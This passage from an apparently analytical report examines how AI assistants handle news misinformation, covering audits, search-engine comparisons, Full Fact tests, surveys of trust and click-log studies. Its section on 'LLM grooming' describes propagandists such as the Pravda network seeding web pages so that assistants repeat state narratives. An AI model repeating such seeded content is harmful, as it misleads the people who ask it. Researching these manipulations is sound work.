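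Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with one point for a debunk and one point off for a repetition, the assistants' score fell from 33 per 100 prompts in 2024 to 30, so they did slightly worse by answering everything. With three points off for a repetition, it fell from −3 to −40. The assistants gave 14 more debunks and 17 more repetitions per 100 prompts than in 2024, so answering everything was an improvement only if a debunk does at least 1.2 times as much good as a repetition does harm.

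This calculation gives no value to a non-response, but the value of not answering depends on what the person does next. A Velmouth resident who gets no answer about the mayor may ring the *Courier* or go to the website that invented the story. The calculation also includes only questions about false claims, where answering is most dangerous. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and a greater readiness to answer made assistants more useful and accurate for some prompts, but a set of false claims contains few such prompts.

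### The same questions in a search engine

The audits showed little about what people would have found without an assistant. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested this by comparing assistants with search engines. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with the AI summaries from the first three.

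On average, the assistants debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six assistants and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise. GPT-5 did much worse in February, when it accepted 64% of the false premises in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. The assistants were newer, but their task was probably also easier, because reports that contradicted the monastery story were already online. Nobody had written an article to correct a mistake that researchers had just added to a question.

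NPR checked whether each answer opened by giving a correct yes or no or challenging the premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer that passed all three tests as a debunk, one that failed all three as a complete failure, and any mixture as "muddled".

Meta AI gave a muddled answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could find no official confirmation. That sentence might have alerted a careful reader, but someone who read only the opening would have come away with a false story attributed to a respectable source.

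To compare the assistants and AI summaries with search engines, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the assistants failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often.

The rule was lenient toward the search engines, because they passed with one accurate link, even at the bottom of the first page, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. That makes the assistants' lead more impressive. But including Yandex may have made search engines as a group look worse than the ones most Americans use. With only 15 narratives, a few unusual stories could also have changed the ranking.

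Google's AI summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the narrative most of the time. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk it, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. The poor result for AI summaries as a group therefore doesn't reflect how Google's performed.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection is partly fair for muddled answers like Meta's, though a caveat in the sixth paragraph is a weak defence. The second is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as typical of everyday use, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between products, which all got the same questions.

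Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the responses, and Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft. Rerunning the 30 questions now would therefore partly measure the effect of these changes.

### Before and after a fact check

The false stories in these tests had often been online for weeks, which gave fact-checkers time to respond. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested AI models at an earlier stage. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their own article on it, and again afterwards.

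Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. One entry on its list can cover several models, as when Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

Most of the errors concerned images and videos, which tests based on written claims mostly leave out. Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv. It added that the footage showed a building on Corkidi Street and that an Israeli outlet had first posted it on 26 October 2024. If those details were not on any page ChatGPT retrieved, it had hallucinated evidence for a false claim.

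Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It repeated the claim after Full Fact published its article. A test containing only false claims would not detect this kind of error, and an overly suspicious assistant would score well on it.

The second round of questions gave mixed results. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly once the fact check was online. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, using Full Fact's work, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

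OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had accessed the models through a developer channel rather than the consumer apps. Google said the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI also said the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, and a model that can't open an image can only guess at what it shows. These are good reasons not to apply the results directly to the apps. Google added that its website "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them, but the retest took place after Full Fact had published its corrections, so it can't show what a user would have read while the claims were spreading.

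### Planted stories or missing ones

Researchers disagree about why assistants repeat these stories. One explanation is that propagandists flood the web with them so that AI systems will pick them up, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The other is that assistants repeat them when there are data voids, where little else is available.

The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who works for NewsGuard, argues that false claims are being seeded deliberately and reports that the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In January 2025 the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives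 "we can actually change worldwide AI". Leaked Russian documents describe a similar aim, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*.

This is strong evidence that some people in Russia want to influence AI systems, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Sadeghi's evidence that they do is a NewsGuard test from March 2025, in which ten assistants repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time.

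Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

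How often the assistants cited Pravda depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. Three prompts were about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five closely matched obscure details in Pravda's articles, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that assistants cite Pravda when they can find little else on the subject. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of its prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as repetitions of it.

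The pattern the researchers found does not rule out seeding. They reason that successful grooming would lead to Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. But a seeded story would also be cited most where no other sources compete with it, so both explanations predict citations mainly on obscure subjects. The researchers reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every sort. This is evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes so broadly will still fill some voids by accident.

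Their data also offer slight evidence that Pravda's sites were not the main source of the false claims in the answers. Copilot produced almost all the Pravda links, but Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have used such sites without linking to them, or it may have just accepted the claim in the question. The researchers consider hallucination unlikely because several assistants gave the same false answer to the same prompt. That argument is weak here because the prompt contained the false claim, so an assistant could agree with it without finding any source.

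Sadeghi accepts that data voids matter, so the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Her examples include Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media invented and then reported killed in Ukraine. Before that, the name had little presence online beyond an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant, so an assistant that searched for the pilot would have found mostly the propaganda.

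The remaining disagreement is about how much the Pravda network adds to what Russian outlets already publish. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some assistants had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian narratives, citing other unreliable sources instead. Sadeghi takes this as a sign of how thoroughly the stories had spread. The finding also suggests that the assistants would have picked up many of these stories without Pravda.

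A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue supports the same conclusion. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, reports that 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Even for neutral questions, the share was 11%. He adds that researchers have too little access to data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. An assistant may also cite a state source without repeating a falsehood, for example by quoting the Russian foreign ministry to report Russia's position.

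More recent work by the British think tank Demos gives some support to the case for seeding. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late head of the Wagner mercenary group founded this fake human rights organisation, which the EU and the United States have sanctioned. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, and endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6%. Most of the other answers discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was sanctioned.

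Nilsson-Julien quotes a Demos researcher as saying that the models mistake the foundation for a genuine human rights group because its creators added hundreds of technical details to make the pages visible to AI systems. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, who co-wrote the study, distinguishes this from tampering with training data because it works on live search results and can take effect at once. However, Demos drew all 50 claims from ten articles by one organisation. Some, such as the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, were so lurid that reputable outlets may never have denied them. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model that was never part of ChatGPT.

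Training data can also contain state propaganda that nobody aimed at AI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a 2026 study in *Nature*, which found that state-controlled media in the training text affects how models discuss politics. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government when the question was in Chinese. The tests dated from 2023 and 2024, but a follow-up on solomonmg, a co-author's website, found that newer models complete phrases from state media from memory at substantially higher rates. Newer models also complete more ordinary web text from memory, so better memory in general may explain the increase.

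### What a published correction changes

If data voids are a large part of the problem, assistants should do better once someone publishes a correction. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined 2,268 answers from four models to questions about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and in the other 16% left it unclear whether the story was true. They rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others.

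Part of that 17-point gap may have other causes. Fact-checkers tend to choose widely spread stories, which also attract ordinary news coverage that contradicts them. But the models sometimes used the specific vocabulary of corrections that were available when they were trained, which suggests that the fact checks themselves had some effect. NPR reports that a working paper by the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Full Fact's before-and-after questions support the same conclusion, since some models cited its articles when they changed their answers.

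*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a study led by Matthew DeVerna, measured how much good evidence helps models check claims. The researchers asked 15 models to reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had given to more than 6,000 claims. According to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best setup's score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is the maximum. Web search helped much less, and unevenly. Because the summaries practically contained the answers, the experiment shows that models can use an existing fact check, but it doesn't show that they could judge a new claim unaided.

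How often people encounter propaganda in a model's answers depends on what they ask. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) tested five prominent models on questions generated automatically from news items and documented Kremlin propaganda. They found substantially lower rates of propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested, and the rates were especially low for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

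However, ordinary questions about a war that thousands of reporters cover are a relatively easy test for assistants. Sadeghi refers to tests in which assistants were particularly likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where fewer reliable sources compete with it. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, which covered five widely spoken languages, the language made little difference.

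Some voids exist only for AI assistants. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, points out that many quality newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media is free to read. National fact-checkers are unlikely to investigate a story about the mayor of Velmouth and a ferry company. The *Courier* might well, but if it blocks the crawler, its correction will reach its own readers and not the people who ask an assistant.

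## What surveys say about use and trust

A false answer about the mayor of Velmouth does little direct harm to residents who don't ask assistants about the news or don't believe the replies. Most figures on how many people ask, and how many say they trust the answers, come from surveys. One very large survey is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets answered online questionnaires for the 2026 edition in January and February, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026).

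### How many people get news from assistants?

In the 2026 survey, 10% of respondents had used an assistant for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, but grew most among people aged 25 to 34.

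Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through search engines and social media. Tobitt reports that use doubled in some countries, reaching 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea, but stayed at 4% in the United Kingdom and 6% in the United States.

Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used assistants for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The most intensive consumers made up 22% of respondents, so they account for about two in five of those who use assistants for news. They have other sources that could contradict a false answer, so the average user today may be harder to mislead than later users.

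US figures vary by survey. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in August 2026 that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Pew asked its question six months after the Reuters Institute did, so some of the growth may have happened in between. The wording also matters, because someone who gets news from ChatGPT now and then may not have done so in the week before a survey. Five points of Pew's six-point rise came from people who answered "sometimes" and one from people who answered "often".

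Another Reuters Institute survey, reported in *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers fewer countries but includes more questions about AI. Felix Simon, who co-wrote the report, summarises the results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). The trend figures come from the six countries that the researchers also surveyed in earlier years.

| Survey | What respondents reported | 2025 | 2026 |
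| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital News Report, 48 markets in 2026 | Using an assistant for news in the past week | 7% | 10% |
| Digital News Report, United States only | The same | 6% | 6% |
| Pew, United States | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% | 15% |
| Generative AI and News Report, six countries | Using AI for news | 6% | 9% |
| Generative AI and News Report, six countries | Using AI to get information in the past week | 24% | 38% |

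Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether a survey asks about "news". In the last two rows, about four times as many people use AI to get information as use it for news. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and 13% used them to get news.

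The surveys probably undercount the people who could receive hallucinated news, and nobody has established by how much. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant how long the Eastgate Bridge will stay shut may think of this as a question about traffic, and could honestly tell a pollster that they never use AI for news. But the answer depends on last night's council vote, so a false one would count as hallucinated news.

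Sampling may push the figures the other way. The Reuters Institute recruits respondents from online panels, and it acknowledges that panel members tend to be better educated and more politically active than the public. If they also follow the news more closely, the 10% figure is probably somewhat high.

### What people want from an assistant

The Reuters Institute asked people in 45 markets who use assistants for news what they had used them for. Of these users, 42% had asked a follow-up question about a story, the most common use in 33 of the markets. Others had asked for the latest news (35%), a summary (34%), help judging a news source (33%) or a version of a story that was easier to understand (30%). Summaries were the most common use in the United Kingdom and Canada. Help judging sources ranked high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Turkey and Hong Kong, which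 have little press freedom.

These tasks carry different risks. Someone who asks for a summary of an article has usually seen the article, or at least its headline, and can check the summary against it, while someone who asks what happened overnight may have nothing to check the answer against. Asking whether a source is reliable is riskier still, because a wrong answer can affect how the person judges many later stories.

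The most common reason for using assistants for news was to get more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%). About a third valued being able to get an answer to any question, and a third used assistants to translate news into their own language. All six assistants in the test by Suzgun and colleagues did worst in Hindi, so some of the people who most need translation may be getting the worst results.

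Simon reports that 64% of respondents who gave reasons for using AI chose faster and easier answers, while 21% chose getting more reliable information than from other sources. People can therefore rely on an assistant without thinking it more reliable than a newspaper. For example, a commuter in a hurry may accept an answer about a bridge closure because checking it would take too long.

### Who says they trust the answers?

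In the Digital News Report, 20% of respondents said they trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who did not.

These figures are consistent if "users" means the tenth of respondents who use chatbots for news, since 44% of that tenth plus 17% of everyone else comes to about 20%. More than three-quarters of the people who trust AI news therefore didn't get any from a chatbot in the week before the survey. Their trust has not yet affected what they believe about the bridge, though it could if they start asking chatbots about the news. More than half of those who use chatbots for news did not say they trusted AI news.

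The 44% figure for trust in assistants covers only users, while the 37% figure for trust in news covers the whole population. Users follow the news more closely than other people and may also trust it more than average, so the two figures don't show that users trust assistants more than journalists.

Simon gives a much higher figure. Across nine countries, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions. Simon's survey and the Digital News Report covered different countries, but the difference in what they asked probably matters more. Simon's respondents were judging answers to questions they had chosen to ask, while the Digital News Report asked about news from chatbots in general, including ones respondents may never have used.

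Trust also varies by brand, partly because some brands are better known than others. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found that 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, and 12% each trusted Copilot and Meta AI. People who have never heard of a product are unlikely to say they trust it, so subtracting the share who distrust it gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, ChatGPT scored +12, Gemini +7, Copilot +5 and Meta AI −4. These scores don't measure accuracy, and in the broadcasters' audit, carried out at about the same time, ChatGPT made significant factual errors more often than Gemini did.

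British respondents were the most sceptical, and more of them distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. Tobitt reports that only 6% of British respondents in the 2026 Digital News Report trusted answers from AI chatbots, though British trust in news was also low, at 30%.

These percentages cannot be used directly to calculate false beliefs, because they measure trust in answers of all kinds rather than the share of wrong answers that people believe without checking. The two can differ, since a reader who generally trusts an assistant might still notice an absurd answer, and a self-described sceptic might accept a false closing date because it sounds routine. Experiments can measure that share directly by showing people answers that the researchers know to be wrong.

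### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Countries where more people trust AI chatbots for news also have more people who use them. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are much more closely related for chatbots than for social media, and it found a similar pattern among individuals. It suggests that trust affects whether people use chatbots for news at all, because they have to choose to open one, while they often come across news on social media by accident.

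This explanation is reasonable, and other evidence gives it some support. When Pew asked Americans who never use chatbots why they don't, concern about accuracy was among the major reasons, according to Gottfried and colleagues. But it ranked behind lack of interest, which six in ten named as a major reason. Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots, but many probably wouldn't use them even if they thought the answers were perfect.

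The correlation could also arise because use increases trust. A person might try ChatGPT out of curiosity, get twenty good answers and come to trust it. Their trust would also grow if the answers only sounded good, even if they were wrong.

A gap in trust between users and non-users can appear even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people try an assistant, 30 of them trust it, and half of the other 70 stop using it. The share of users who trust the assistant then rises from 30% to 46% (30 of 65).

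A third factor could affect both trust and use. Younger people, for example, may be more comfortable with new technology and so more likely both to trust assistants and to use them. The comparison between countries has the same weakness. Assistants are more popular for news where people already rely on search engines, social media and news aggregators, and people used to getting news that way may find it easier to trust another intermediary. A stronger correlation between trust and use does not rule out these explanations.

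To separate these explanations, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they start using an assistant, or randomly assign people to use one. If trust comes first, the remaining non-users will stay wary unless something else changes their minds. If use builds trust, the 17% figure will rise towards 44% as people find assistants built into their phones and search engines.

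### Four per cent, or two in five?

In the Digital News Report, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said that they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% figure does not mean that 96% of people who get news from an assistant hardly ever look at the source.

But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news. Tobitt reports that 42% of those users say they always or often click through. In South Korea, the figure was 56% of users, compared with 8% of all respondents. In Denmark, it was 26% of users.

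The comparison with search engines has the same problem. Many more people get news from search engines than from chatbots, so a larger share of the population would click through from search even if each user clicked equally often. If 45% of respondents used search engines for news, 19% of all respondents would also be about two in five of those users. The published comparison helps publishers see where their visitors come from, but it can't show that chatbot users are less curious.

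People who clicked through from a chatbot had somewhat different reasons from those who clicked from search engines or social media. Their main reason was wanting more detail, at 51%, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely to click to verify the news or find out about the source, so the links could help people catch errors.

Two in five is still probably too high. Respondents may not remember what they did, and some will exaggerate because checking a source sounds responsible. "Often" could mean one answer in three to one person and nine in ten to another. The Reuters Institute warns that the replies may overestimate or underestimate actual behaviour, which click records can measure better. People who do often check sources may still not find the sentence that matters.

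### People who see AI answers without asking

Many more people encounter AI through search engines than open an assistant for news. In the six-country survey of 2025, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. In the nine-country survey of 2026, 57% had seen or engaged with one, according to Simon.

Survey respondents cannot always report accurately whether they have seen an AI answer in their search results. In 2025, 19% did not know. In France, 29% said they had, although Google, the country's most popular search engine, had apparently not yet launched AI Overviews there. Some may have used another search engine, while others may have mistaken an ordinary web page extract for an AI answer. Surveys would undercount exposure if people mistook AI summaries for ordinary results.

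The share of Americans who say they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in August 2026, and 77% said they saw them at least sometimes. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, notes that summaries may have become more common, that people may notice them more, or both. The share who were unsure fell from 13% to 9%, which suggests that the increase is partly due to people noticing summaries more.

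In the same survey, 65% said they never get news from chatbots. Since 77% see AI summaries at least sometimes, at least 42% of American adults must be in both groups (77 + 65 − 100 = 42).

Not all of those summaries are about news. Google restricts them for breaking stories, and they seldom appear for political searches. But seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) adds that people often do so to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. A resident who doubts what ChatGPT told them about the bridge might look it up on Google and find a second AI answer based on the same bad page, which would seem to confirm the first.

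In the 2025 survey, half of the people who had seen AI answers said they trusted them. Many said this was because the answers were quick or because AI draws on a vast amount of information, and some said they checked other sources on health or politics. Thirty-three percent said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% regularly clicked the links in them, compared with 20% of people who distrusted the answers. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to read further rather than to check, or that they may check, find that the source agrees, and trust the next answer more. Another possibility is that people who distrust AI answers scroll past them to the ordinary results, which would be a sensible way to avoid errors but would count as not clicking.

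### The errors people notice, and the ones they don't

Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about half of people who got news from chatbots said this, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

The 57% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how often assistants are wrong. If an assistant gets one answer in 20 wrong, someone who asks it 50 questions has a 92% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, so even a fairly accurate assistant will give most regular users an error to report. Some respondents will also have counted true reports as errors because they did not want to believe them.

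A greater difficulty is that people can report only the errors they notice. Suppose two people each get 1,000 answers. One gets 40 wrong answers and the other 20, but each notices 10. Both would give a pollster the same reply, though the first missed 30 errors and the second missed 10. The rise since 2025 could mean that assistants got worse, that users got better at spotting mistakes, or that they asked more questions. Newer models have generally done better on automated tests, which makes the first explanation less likely, but those tests used different questions from the ones the public asks.

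The same limit applies when people judge whether AI leaves them better informed. About three in ten American adults told Pew in February 2026 that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said that chatbots hurt. About half of adults don't use chatbots at all, so the verdict among those who do is very favourable. They may be right, but a resident who wrongly believes that the bridge will reopen in six weeks also feels well informed until it fails to reopen.

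When people notice an error, they may blame the wrong organisation. If an assistant invents a quotation and credits it to the *Courier*, readers may blame the newspaper because it is the one named. Some evidence suggests that audiences hold publishers to account for AI. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* surveyed 2,000 British adults in April and May 2025 about the use of AI in media. Although 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern it, people still held media brands directly responsible.

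That survey was mainly about media organisations' own use of AI, for which it is fair to blame them. It doesn't show whom readers would blame if ChatGPT misquoted a newspaper that had no part in the answer. If many of them blamed the newspaper, noticing the error would do less good than the calculation of false beliefs assumes. A reader who rejected the invented quotation might also stop believing the *Courier*'s accurate report of the vote.

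## What records of behaviour show

Records of visits and clicks, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center used software to log every page visited by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing.

### Clicks with and without an AI summary

The 900 people made 68,879 different Google searches during the month. Pew Research Center repeated each search in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, and 18% did. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports what each person did after searching.

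| Next action, as a share of visits to a results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | (no summary) |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew's 1% click rate is hard to reconcile with surveys, in which a third of people who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked the links. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so it missed some clicks, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

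The comparison between the two columns is not controlled, because Google does not show summaries at random. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Many short searches are just a way to reach a website. Someone who types "velmouth courier" wants the newspaper's home page and will click on it whatever else appears, while someone who asks when the clocks go back may never have meant to visit a site. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if nobody read the summaries.

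Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a statistical model that allowed for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when there was a summary. The odds of ending the session were about 60% higher with a summary for searches not worded as questions, but only about 20% higher for questions. The researchers accept that they can't make causal claims from these data. The model doesn't account for whether a search needs a one-line answer or a whole article, and a summary that Pew found in April may not have been there in March.

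### Hiding the summaries at random

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2026 in which 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen third of them, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. Another third or so saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

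People made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when Google showed a summary and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so summaries cut clicks by about 38% (39.8% in a later version of the paper). The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced a summary anyway, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page.

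Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was smaller, at around 15%. The overall loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often.

People clicked no outside link in 72% of searches with an AI summary and 54% of searches without one. So out of every 100 searches with a summary, about 18 ended without a visit to another site that would otherwise have happened. In another 54, people would have stayed on the results page anyway, reading headlines and extracts instead of an AI answer. For most searches, then, the alternative to the summary is a glance at the links, not a careful reading of an article.

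Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figure of 1% is much lower because it is a share of page visits. As a share of clicks on pages with a summary, it is about 11%.

Another group in the experiment used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their searches. They clicked through to publishers even less, but many dropped out or installed other software to avoid it, so those who stayed were probably the ones who liked it most. All the participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers. They searched for many kinds of things, including shoes and football scores, so the effect on news questions alone could be different.

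None of these records shows whether anyone believed an answer. The resident of Velmouth may read in a summary that the bridge will close for six weeks, find that odd, and ring a neighbour or open the *Courier* on a phone that the researchers aren't tracking. The log would show a search with no click, as it would for someone who believed the summary. A click is also ambiguous, because people follow links both to check a claim and to read more about one they already accept.

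### Visits to news sites

News sites probably lose fewer visits on breaking stories than on other subjects, because Google turns off its AI summaries for some of those searches and shows a row of news articles instead. MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* reports an analysis by Define Media Group in which clicks from ordinary search results fell by 42% after Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025. Publishers' traffic from breaking news rose by 103% between November 2024 and early 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, and wars bring readers to news sites with or without AI, so neither number measures the effect of the summaries. Still, the contrast suggests that explainers and background articles are more likely to lose visits to the summaries than breaking news is.

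Outside news, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, using data from December 2023 to December 2024. After AI Overviews arrived, search traffic to the English versions fell substantially relative to the others. The estimate averages over all searches, including those that showed no summary, so it probably understates the effect of a summary when one appears. Agarwal and Sen point out that, without random assignment, a comparison like this can't fully rule out other causes that affected one language more than another.

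Fewer visits mean less money for many of these sites. Xu and colleagues found visible advertisements on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

Adding AI answers to a newspaper's own search may not reduce the number of articles people open. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of the *Washington Post* in late 2024. Some of them saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the site's usual search results. They opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each opened about 6% more articles overall. The researchers warn that this may not carry over to Google, where extra searches may keep people on Google instead of bringing them to a publisher.

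Readers with AI answers reportedly consumed 82% more information. But this figure counts every answer on the screen as consumed, and you can't tell from the log whether anybody read it.

### What people ask ChatGPT

Browsing records show which pages people visit, but not what they type into an assistant. Researchers need the conversations for that, and the companies hold them. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. Software removed personal details, and a language model then put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No person read the messages. To test the method, the team compared the model's choices with human ones on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

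Messages seeking information rose from 14% of the total in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Overall use grew almost sixfold in the same period, to 2.6 billion messages a day, so requests for information rose about tenfold, to roughly 630 million a day.

The number of these requests that concerned the news is unknown. The study divides information requests into specific facts, products to buy, and recipes. Specific facts include current events, but also things like the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Some news use falls into other categories. A request to summarise a pasted article counts as writing, and a question about the best way to drive to work while a bridge is shut would probably count as practical guidance. Even if only 1% of the information requests were about news, that would be more than six million a day, enough for a low error rate to produce many false answers.

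The sample leaves out people who used ChatGPT logged out, people who said they were under 18, and deleted conversations. If people who want one quick fact tend not to log in, the study undercounts them.

Chatterji and colleagues also used a model to judge from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. By July 2025, exchanges rated good outnumbered those rated bad by more than four to one. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, because a resident who believes a false reopening date has no reason to complain.

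### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On the social network X, anyone can tag Grok beneath a post and ask whether it is true, and the question and reply are public. This question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site, according to Indicator. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events.

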